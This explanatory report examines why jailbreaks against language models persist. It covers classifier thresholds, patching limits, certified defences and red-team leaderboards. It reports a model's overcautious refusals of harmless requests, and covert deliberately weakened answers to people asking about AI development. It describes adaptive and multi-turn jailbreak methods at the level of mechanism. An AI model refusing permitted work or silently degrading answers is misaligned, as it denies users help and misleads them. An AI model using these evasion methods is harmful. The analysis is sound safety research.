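If this explanation is right, each safeguard should do well against some kinds of attack and badly against others. Xu and colleagues found that pattern when they tested different safeguards on the same small model, Mistral-7B. The safeguards included Llama Guard, which reads the prompt, and Hidden State Guard, which reads the model's internal activity. The table gives the percentage by which each reduced the success rate of four kinds of attack.

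| Kind of attack | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts found by automated search | 99% | 100% |
| Requests in other languages | 87% | 20% |
| Prompts that another AI model keeps rewriting | 25% | 96% |
| Conversations that lead up to the request | 21% | 32% |

Both safeguards did poorly against attacks carried out over a conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because safety training consists mostly of short, single exchanges. This explanation fits the idea of mismatched generalisation.

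A fix may not carry over from one model to another either. Xu and colleagues also tested a method that retrains the main model. The method cut the success rate of one type of attack by 97% on a small Llama model but by only 23% on Mistral-7B. Developers therefore have to retest a patch on each new model.

Whether a jailbreak works on a given model can even depend on the system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models with three attack methods. They produced jailbreak prompts against each model in its default setting, then submitted the same prompts after adding a system prompt that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. These descriptions had nothing to do with safety, and the models still refused every harmful request that came without a jailbreak.

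In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the jailbreak more successful. The largest change was on Llama-2-7B, where a conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack from 2% to 58%. The same personality raised the success rate of a second attack on that model by only four percentage points and did not change that of the third, so a developer could not solve the problem by forbidding conscientiousness. Personalities sometimes made attacks less successful, and on another model one personality cut an attack's success rate from 54% to 2%.

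Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts that users had shared online and tried them on a model that an attack had jailbroken 14% of the time. Telling the model to be a philosophy tutor raised the rate to 64%, and telling it to be a performance engineer, who makes software run faster, lowered it to 4%.

They also looked for a cause inside one of the models and found a pattern of internal activity that predicted very accurately whether a jailbreak would succeed. System prompts that shifted the model further along this pattern had higher success rates. But the researchers don't claim that the pattern causes the failures, so it is not yet the equivalent of a faulty line in a program.

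This matters for patching because the businesses that build on a model usually write their own system prompts. The detective publisher might tell its chatbot to talk like a weary police inspector. A developer that reruns old jailbreaks only in the default setting could miss one that works when the model plays the inspector. The size of the problem in current products is unknown, since Park and colleagues tested small, older models without separate classifiers and did not test patches. A classifier that reads only the user's message would classify it the same way whatever the system prompt, although the main model's response might still change.

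### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it learns about. Peng and colleagues note that patching works better if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak for a crime has good reason to keep it private. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking techniques to get help with weapons and attack planning.

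Monitoring can uncover some private jailbreaks, but it works best on those that people use often. Piet and colleagues accept that their automated check may miss a jailbreak the first time, reasoning that a widely used one will soon come up again. A jailbreak that one group uses five times may not come up again after the check misses it.

Reporting a jailbreak can be difficult. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay, both work with researchers who test models, so they have an interest in better reporting channels. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks, and that most of these require a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to tell all of them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with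 evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

### Copies that the developer cannot update

When a company runs a model on its own servers, a patch reaches every user as soon as the company installs it. The company also has to patch or retire each older model it still offers. The security firm 0DIN found far more working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7 than on Fable 5, which suggests that older models can be much easier to jailbreak.

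Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run a private copy. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make people install it, delete the old one, or use a classifier. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it to stop refusing, and then they don't need a jailbreak.

Old jailbreaks can still work on other models after the large companies have patched them. Xu and colleagues took prompts produced against one set of models and tried them on a second set. For three of their 13 attack methods, the prompts worked better on the second set than on the first, probably because the second set had weaker safeguards. Some newer open-weight models are also poorly protected. An average of 62% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3-235B, from 2025, slightly more than against GPT-3.5, from 2023.

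Patching a closed model helps less if attackers can get the same ability from an open-weight model, which nobody can patch. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the reporting of security flaws, says that CAISI evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap persists, patching a closed model denies attackers an ability for some months, until open-weight models catch up.

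Before release, a developer can try to build a safeguard into a model's parameters by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective in open-weight models of proteins, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training by anyone who has a copy. If a user restores the missing knowledge, the developer can't remove it from that user's copy.

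### Harm that comes before the fix

Fast patching helps most when an attacker needs the jailbreak for a long time. A fraudster who wants a model to write to thousands of victims loses most of the benefit if the developer patches the jailbreak on the second day. Peng and colleagues make this long-term need a condition for relying on fast patches, and add that each failure must do little damage. They warn that patching alone may be inadequate where one harmful answer can directly cause substantial harm. If a model has already given someone instructions for making a weapon, a later patch can only block further requests.

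If an attacker finds a jailbreak first, at least one misuse comes before the patch, however fast the developer works. The developer may get a warning if people try the jailbreak on something trivial before they use it for something dangerous. Peng and colleagues give the example of getting a model to repeat a swear word. But a careful attacker can skip that stage. Fable 5's patch took 18 days, which would have been more than enough time to copy out an answer.

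### What repeated patching can achieve

Patching is still useful. Most attackers don't invent new techniques, and a patch that blocks a whole family of prompts makes the published ones useless on that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize the companies in other respects, say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has argued that such fixes require long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, built its leaderboard attacks by combining simple public techniques. Two of the four models withstood the attacks, so those techniques can be stopped.

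Safeguards have also improved over time. AISI found this progress in its tests of leading models, although every system remained vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In tests by Xu and colleagues, one attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-3.5 but 1% of the time on the 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They attribute part of the improvement to repeated rounds of testing and repair, and to training models to reason about their rules before they answer.

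Repeated patching should also make the next jailbreak harder to find, but this depends on which ones the developer removes. An attacker needs only one technique that works and can choose the easiest, so removing a difficult technique while an easy one still works does not make the attacker's task harder.

Xu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet largely resisted one attack but was still vulnerable to another that used far fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Theifrst attack, which used the most tokens of any they measured, needed about 444,000 for each forbidden request. It succeeded 95% of the time on the older GPT-3.5 and 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second used fewer than 6,000 tokens and succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 80% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

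## Why wider blocking also refuses legitimate requests

A developer could stop every jailbreak by making its model refuse every request. The detective publisher's chatbot would never reveal a murderer if it answered every question with "I can't discuss that", but nobody would use it. A claim that a model resists jailbreaks therefore means little without a measure of how often the model still answers legitimate requests. Some of the mathematical arguments that a jailbreak always remains assume a useful model, because a model that refused everything would have no jailbreaks.

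Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for the crime's history. It gives each model a risk score out of 100 for its answers to the adversarial prompts and measures the percentage of harmless prompts the model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had a low risk score of 13 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, refused only 0.5% of them but had a risk score of 74.

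Other results don't show the trade-off between safety and usefulness that these two models suggest. OpenAI's o3 had a lower risk score than Claude 3.5 Haiku (16 against 30) and also refused fewer harmless prompts (7% against 13%). Better safeguards can reduce both kinds of error. The trade-off is unavoidable when a developer keeps the same classifier and changes only how readily it blocks.

### The threshold and the safety margin

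A classifier blocks requests that score at or above a threshold. If a developer lowers that threshold, the classifier also blocks every request that scores between the new threshold and the old one. Some of these requests are harmful, and the rest are false positives, meaning legitimate requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

Anthropic deliberately sets its threshold low enough to block some requests that it considers probably harmless, and it accepts the resulting false positives. It calls these requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

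The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a disguise has to lower a request's score further to get it through. Suppose a request for an attack program scores 90, a request to debug a login page scores 60, and a disguise takes 20 points off either. If the threshold is 75, the disguised attack request scores 70 and gets through. If the threshold is 50, the classifier still blocks it, and the disguise works only for the debugging request, which drops to 40. Anthropic would call that a minor jailbreak. But with the threshold at 50, the classifier also blocks anyone who asks for the debugging help openly. A disguise that took off 50 points would get the attack request past both thresholds, so a margin makes jailbreaks harder but doesn't rule them out.

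### The same words from a defender and an attacker

In cybersecurity and biology, harmful requests often look like legitimate ones, so a wide margin also blocks legitimate requests. They look alike because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the four categories it trains its cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart.

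| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
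| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

Penetration testing shows the difficulty best. A company hires a specialist to break into its network and report how they did it. The specialist needs the same help as a criminal and may ask for it in the same words. According to Anthropic, the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A prompt is poor evidence of either, because a criminal can also claim to have the owner's permission. The detective publisher has the same problem when someone asks its chatbot to summarise the last chapter. The request may come from a teacher preparing a class or from a reader who has skipped ahead.

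Even the prohibited category includes methods defenders regularly use, such as evading detection software. Anthropic blocks these methods because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. The classifier will therefore block some legitimate requests even when it works as intended.

Whether a request should be blocked can also change over time. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, but let it find the rest. That boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, and it is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until somebody has found it.

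Biology has similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about either process could come from a medical researcher or from someone who wants the dangerous substance itself.

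### What the last missed request costs

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one in 100 blocked requests would be harmful.

This happens because harmful requests are rare. If half of the 10 million requests were harmful, the same classifier would wrongly block about 5,000 requests and correctly block nearly 5 million.

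Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold to catch the one request the classifier missed. That request scored low because it looked like ordinary work, so many ordinary requests score at least as high. If 2% of ordinary requests do, the new threshold blocks about 200,000 legitimate requests. The table compares this setting with the original and a more permissive one.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per additional harmful one caught |
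|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 of 100 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Medium | 99 of 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Low | 100 of 100 | 200,000 | 190,000 |

The numbers are invented, but whenever lower-scoring requests are less likely to be harmful, each further cut to the threshold refuses more legitimate requests for every additional harmful one it blocks. The last row also overstates the benefit of lowering the threshold, because an attacker can rewrite a blocked request until it scores below the new one.

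Whether catching the last harmful request justifies 190,000 wrong blocks depends on what that request would have led to. That many wrong blocks may be acceptable if the request would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but they are clearly unreasonable if it would have revealed a software flaw that any scanner can find. Wrong blocks can also reduce security, for example when a hospital's engineer can't get help repairing a vulnerable system. A developer can make each wrong block less harmful by passing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, so that the user still gets an answer.

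### The complaints about Fable 5

Anthropic warned when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". The next day, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, although Fable 5 soon began answering it normally. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained in a post quoted by SC Media that the model refused tasks as harmless as reading a blog post.

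One possible reason is that the classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a file or search result can trigger a block even though the user didn't type it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

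At launch, Anthropic reported a switch in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions rather than requests and includes correct blocks, so it is not a false positive rate. If each session contained 20 requests and one session in 20 contained a single block, the classifiers would be blocking one request in 400. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took the figure for a false positive rate and reported seeing many more blocks of legitimate security prompts in testing.

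The average block rate also understates how often Fable 5 blocks people who ask mostly about biology or hacking, because most people rarely ask about either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects measurements by outside testers. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the company's test tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

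Vals AI also ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions, but Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly. Switching to a weaker model can lower scores more on harder work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the same model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards.

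When people asked for help developing leading AI models, Fable 5 at first gave them deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. An attacker who sees a block learns which wording failed. A developer that tells users when it blocks a request may therefore need a wider margin, which blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. It does this for biology but not for cybersecurity, where its false positive rate is higher.

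Patches can also add false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more of them as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats. The June patch for the Amazon technique increased false positives in coding and debugging. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that after the model's return, users complained that the filters blocked many software tasks. The article draws on posts on sites such as Reddit, which can't show how common the problem was.

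### Retraining the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere. The company did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate those uses from ordinary ones, and says that waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

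In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for which content to block and which to allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. After internal and outside experts commented, it used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model on biology questions about 85% less often. It could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

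Raising the blocking threshold lets through every request in a certain band of scores, including the harmful ones. Retraining changes the scores themselves, so it can reduce false positives without missing more attacks. But an 85% drop in blocks doesn't establish that this happened, because a classifier that had merely become more permissive could produce the same drop. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" block harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement doesn't include the rates of missed attacks before and after the change.

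The later reductions need the same caution. In September, Anthropic reported that with Fable 5.1, its cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says that its safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks came from imprecise classifiers and were not needed for safety.

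### Verifying who is asking

When a defender and an attacker send the same text, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, but a developer can use information about the sender to do so. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that organisations that pass the vetting can use a version of the model with fewer restrictions in their field. The detective publisher could similarly give teachers a login that lets them discuss endings.

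Verification would also reduce the number of wrong blocks the public classifier makes. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong blocks in the earlier example affect security and biology professionals, and that all of those professionals get verified access. The public classifier would then make only 2,000 wrong blocks at the same threshold. The developer could also lower the public threshold to block more requests, and this would affect fewer legitimate users than it would without verification.

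Many legitimate users won't obtain verified access. Anthropic said in an earlier description of its exemptions from some classifiers that it vets users by hand, checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. A student or a self-employed researcher may struggle to pass such checks. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. Verified accounts are also worth stealing because they have looser safeguards.

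A developer can also use what it knows about an account without requiring a formal application. Anthropic says it uses "account trust signals" for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to block fewer legitimate requests. This could help people who would never apply for verification, but it could also help an attacker who builds up a trustworthy-looking account.

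## Why testing cannot show that no jailbreak remains

Even if every attack in a round of red-teaming fails, the developer can't conclude that no jailbreak exists. That would require knowing how the safeguards respond to every possible prompt. Coverage is the share of possible inputs for which a test or proof shows that the safeguards hold, and any test of a language model has tiny coverage.

### Counting the prompts

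A model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is a realistic size, there are 100,000 possible prompts of one token, 10 billion of two tokens, and 100,000^100, or 10^500, of 100 tokens. A hundred tokens is a short paragraph, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

A tester who had submitted a trillion 100-token prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^29, which is less than one in 10^470 of the possible prompts of that length.

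Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, but testers can't ignore them, because automated searches have found jailbreaks that look like gibberish to a person. There are also too many meaningful prompts to test. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Even with strict limits on how the blocks could fit together, they counted more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,500, or fewer than one in 60,000.

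### Why size alone does not rule out a proof

Engineers regularly prove things about computer chips that have too many possible inputs to test. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3 × 10^38. But a simple version of the circuit consists of 64 identical stages. Each stage adds one binary digit from each number and a carry from the stage before it, so it has only eight possible inputs. An engineer can prove that the circuit adds every pair of numbers correctly by checking all eight and checking that each stage passes its carry to the next.

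For this proof, the engineer needs an exact definition of a correct output, which arithmetic supplies, and a structure that breaks the problem into parts small enough to check.

Language models are neural networks, and some neural networks are simple enough for a similar approach. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took a few numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. The researchers could state a property as limits on numbers, for example how the network must score a manoeuvre when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They also showed that, in the worst case, the computing time for such proofs may grow exponentially with network size.

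Leading language models are vastly larger, and their developers have no definition of "harmful" precise enough to use in a proof. Proving that no jailbreak exists requires an exact rule for which prompts are harmful and another for whether a jailbreak has succeeded (Judge in Xu and colleagues' definition).

Timm and colleagues' procedure shows how far current practice is from such a rule. An AI model scored each answer on how fully it complied with the request, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. The answer counted as a success if all three scores were high enough. When the researchers checked 600 of these verdicts by hand, the AI judge agreed with people 89% of the time but missed 24% of the true jailbreaks.

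The human verdicts weren't exact either. The people labelling the answers were instructed to use their "best judgment" about whether an answer gave practical help. Their agreement was high, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outside experts also disagreed in part about how harmful some requests about chemicals and explosives were, because the same knowledge has industrial and educational uses.

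A developer could avoid this difficulty by choosing a classifier as the judge and proving that the model never produces an answer the classifier flags, but the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier misses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitoring system for that family of models caught 95% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set and 81% of the cybersecurity cases.

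The detective publisher has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it adds a program that deletes the murderer's name from every answer, it can prove that its chatbot never prints the name. But a reader can still learn who did it if the chatbot says that the killer is the only character with a wooden leg. To prove that the chatbot never reveals the murderer, the publisher would need a formal definition of "reveals the murderer" that covers every possible hint.

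Language models also lack a structure usable in a proof. An engineer knows what each stage of the adding circuit should do with each input, but nobody can write a comparable list for the parts of a language model, even though its developer can inspect every number in it. Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on a huge number of parameters acting together. Some theorists argue that a complete proof is impossible in principle, but these practical obstacles already explain why no developer has one.

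### What certified defences guarantee

Researchers have proved narrower claims about language models. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee against a precisely defined set of attacks. One example is erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues published in 2023. It protects against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful request to make the safeguards fail.

The simplest version covers strings added to the end of a prompt. To protect against additions of up to 20 tokens, for example, a safety classifier checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to its last 20. The system blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of these 21 versions.

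If an attacker adds 20 tokens or fewer to a request, one of the 21 versions is the original request. So if the classifier flags the original, the system will block the request whichever tokens the attacker adds. With 21 checks, the defender covers all 10^100 possible strings of exactly 20 tokens. This is the same kind of gain that the chip engineer gets from checking eight cases per stage, and it confirms that the size of the input space is not the basic obstacle.

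The guarantee covers only text that the attacker adds to a harmful request. It doesn't cover an attacker who translates the request, puts it in code, presents it as ordinary repair work or spreads it over a conversation, because the original request then doesn't appear in any of the 21 versions. The guarantee also depends on the classifier flagging the original request when nothing has been added.

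The computation required grows quickly as the guarantee widens. If the attacker may scatter the extra tokens anywhere in the prompt, the defender has to check every way of removing them. For a 100-token prompt with up to five scattered additions, that means checking about 79 million versions.

Each additional check also creates another chance of a false positive. If a reader asks the publisher's chatbot "Who is the murderer in Macbeth?", the system checks shortened versions such as "Who is the murderer" and blocks the harmless question.

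Other certified defences use randomness. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random and goes by how the model responds to most of them. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that an attack stops working once enough of its characters change. That is plausible for a string of gibberish but not for a persuasive story, which still works with a few spelling mistakes.

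These defences can greatly increase coverage, but they cover only attacks that someone has defined mathematically. Most of the jailbreaks in the earlier sections change how a request is presented without changing what it asks for, and nobody has mathematically defined all the ways to do that.

### The rule of three

Without a proof, a developer can still draw a statistical conclusion from a test that finds no failures. Suppose the publisher picks 1,500 questions at random from those its readers have asked, submits them to a new version of the chatbot, and finds that it never reveals the murderer. The chatbot might still fail on other questions, and the publisher wants to know how often it could fail and still pass this test.

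If the chatbot fails on a share p of such questions, the chance that it passes all of 1,500 random ones is (1 − p)^1500. That chance is about 22% when p is 0.1%, about 5% when p is 0.2%, and about one in 1,800 when p is 0.5%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 0.5%, but it does not rule out a rate of 0.1%.

By the rule of three, if n random trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,500 trials, the limit is 0.2%. The rule comes from the probability of seeing no failure in n trials, which is (1 − p)^n when the failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 0.05, the threshold statisticians usually use, and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

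The upper limit on the failure rate falls slowly as the publisher runs more trials without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one question in a million causes a failure, the publisher would need three million such trials. Even at that rate, a product that answers millions of questions a day could fail regularly.

A more serious limitation is that the result applies only to questions from the same source as the sample, which here means the questions the publisher's readers normally ask. Most of those readers were not trying to trick the chatbot, so their questions reveal little about what someone trying to trick it would ask.

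### Why the bound does not carry over to attackers

The publisher could instead draw its sample from a large collection of jailbreak attempts. This is better, but the rule of three would then apply only to an attacker who also picks attempts from that collection at random. A real attacker can use the result of each attempt to choose the next one.

A padlock with six dials of ten digits each opens on one of a million combinations. A tester who tries 1,500 random combinations will almost certainly fail to open it, and can correctly conclude that fewer than 0.2% of combinations work. A thief who tries combinations in random order, without repeating any, will still open it after about 500,000 attempts on average.

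Now suppose that each dial clicks when it reaches the correct digit. The thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 60 attempts. A tester who ignores the clicks gets the same result and the same 0.2% limit for both padlocks, although the clicking one is thousands of times easier to open.

A language model can give an attacker feedback, as the clicks do. The model may refuse one version of a request and partly answer another, or a visible block may show that a particular wording triggered the classifier. By keeping the changes that helped, the attacker can reach a successful prompt that random sampling would almost never find.

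Testers distinguish fixed attacks from adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, found that adaptive attacks broke most of the defences it examined, although many had seemed almost unbreakable when their developers tested them against fixed attacks.

A good adaptive test uses skilled attackers, gives them time and feedback, and lets them change their method when it fails. This is more realistic than a fixed test, but the rule of three doesn't apply to the results, because the attempts depend on each other and a different team might have tried different things. If a skilled team finds nothing after a month, that is strong evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, but no formula converts it into the percentage of prompts that would jailbreak the model.

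### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published the comparison that Timm and colleagues describe in full. They built 1,500 attacks and ran them against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks by combining building blocks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from combinations that tend to work in practice.

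The forbidden requests covered five areas, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and continued only with those that succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, and used the full set only for those that again succeeded on at least half. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

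| Model | Found by random search (1,000 attacks) | Found with expert guidance (500 attacks) | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

These results also show how much a failure rate depends on who chooses the attacks. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert used the same building blocks as the program and did not adapt the attacks to either model. Someone who knew only the 2% figure for Gemini would have badly underestimated what an experienced person could do.

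The researchers calculated the costs from the fees for using each model. The $58 and $278 are the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Their second method estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one and confirm that it works reliably. By that method, the cost in four of the five areas was between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology it was more than $14,200 on both, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak there. The method changes individual figures a good deal. For hacking on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, while the second method gives $206. But the ranking of the models stayed the same under all the assumptions the researchers tried.

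The announcement also describes Grok 4.5 as failing in every area tested, which the biology result in the full report contradicts.

The automated judge may partly explain that result for biology, because it missed a third of the true biology jailbreaks in the sample that people checked. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses must have been less evenly spread than that, because the same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a strict threshold and a judge that misses many successes make it easier for a model to finish with no universal jailbreaks recorded. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks may include more jailbreaks than they counted.

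For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only 1,000 of the 1,500 attacks were random draws, so the rule of three implies that at most about 0.3% of the combinations in FAR.AI's collection are likely to be universal jailbreaks by its definition. The collection contains more than 100 million combinations, so finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random draws is compatible with 300,000 combinations working, though the true number may well be zero.

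The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning. The researchers calculated how many combinations an attacker picking at random would have to try, on average, to find one that works if at most a small share of them do. They then multiplied this number by the cost of each try. Because the figure is an average, a lucky attacker could pay much less. It also applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so it leaves out the cost of building it.

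The most important limitation is that the researchers excluded every attack that repeatedly queries the model and adjusts to its responses, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the test is weakest for the two models that passed it. One of the methods they name is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026 and that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

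Fable 5's clean result in FAR.AI's July test is also compatible with the 11 known jailbreaks that 0DIN reported on the same model in June. Those jailbreaks did not have to meet FAR.AI's 75% standard, and Anthropic had added a classifier before FAR.AI's test.

### What the UK's testers found in GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol allows an unusually direct comparison because AISI attacked the same model with adaptive methods in the weeks around its release. The public account is in OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July 2026. AISI's blog has no post on the finding.

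OpenAI and AISI worked in rounds. In each one, AISI looked for jailbreaks and reported them, and OpenAI then changed its safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some of them worked on long tasks that the model carried out by itself, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also did not seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill.

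Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, a few days after the system card came out, and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several important ways.

OpenAI gave AISI much better information than an ordinary attacker would have. AISI could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored the model's answers, knew the exact wording of the rules that this system applied, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outside attacker would presumably need longer than a few hours, though how much longer is unknown.

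AISI also tested versions from before the launch, and OpenAI patched what AISI found, so some of the jailbreaks AISI used might have stopped working by the time FAR.AI began testing. The standards for a "universal" jailbreak also differed. OpenAI describes it as one that works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, and does not use FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

These differences make it impossible to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had a universal jailbreak on the day FAR.AI tested it. It's more likely than not that at least one remained, because AISI had succeeded in every round up to then, including the rounds that followed a patch, and the fixed attacks in FAR.AI's test would not have revealed an adaptive jailbreak. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

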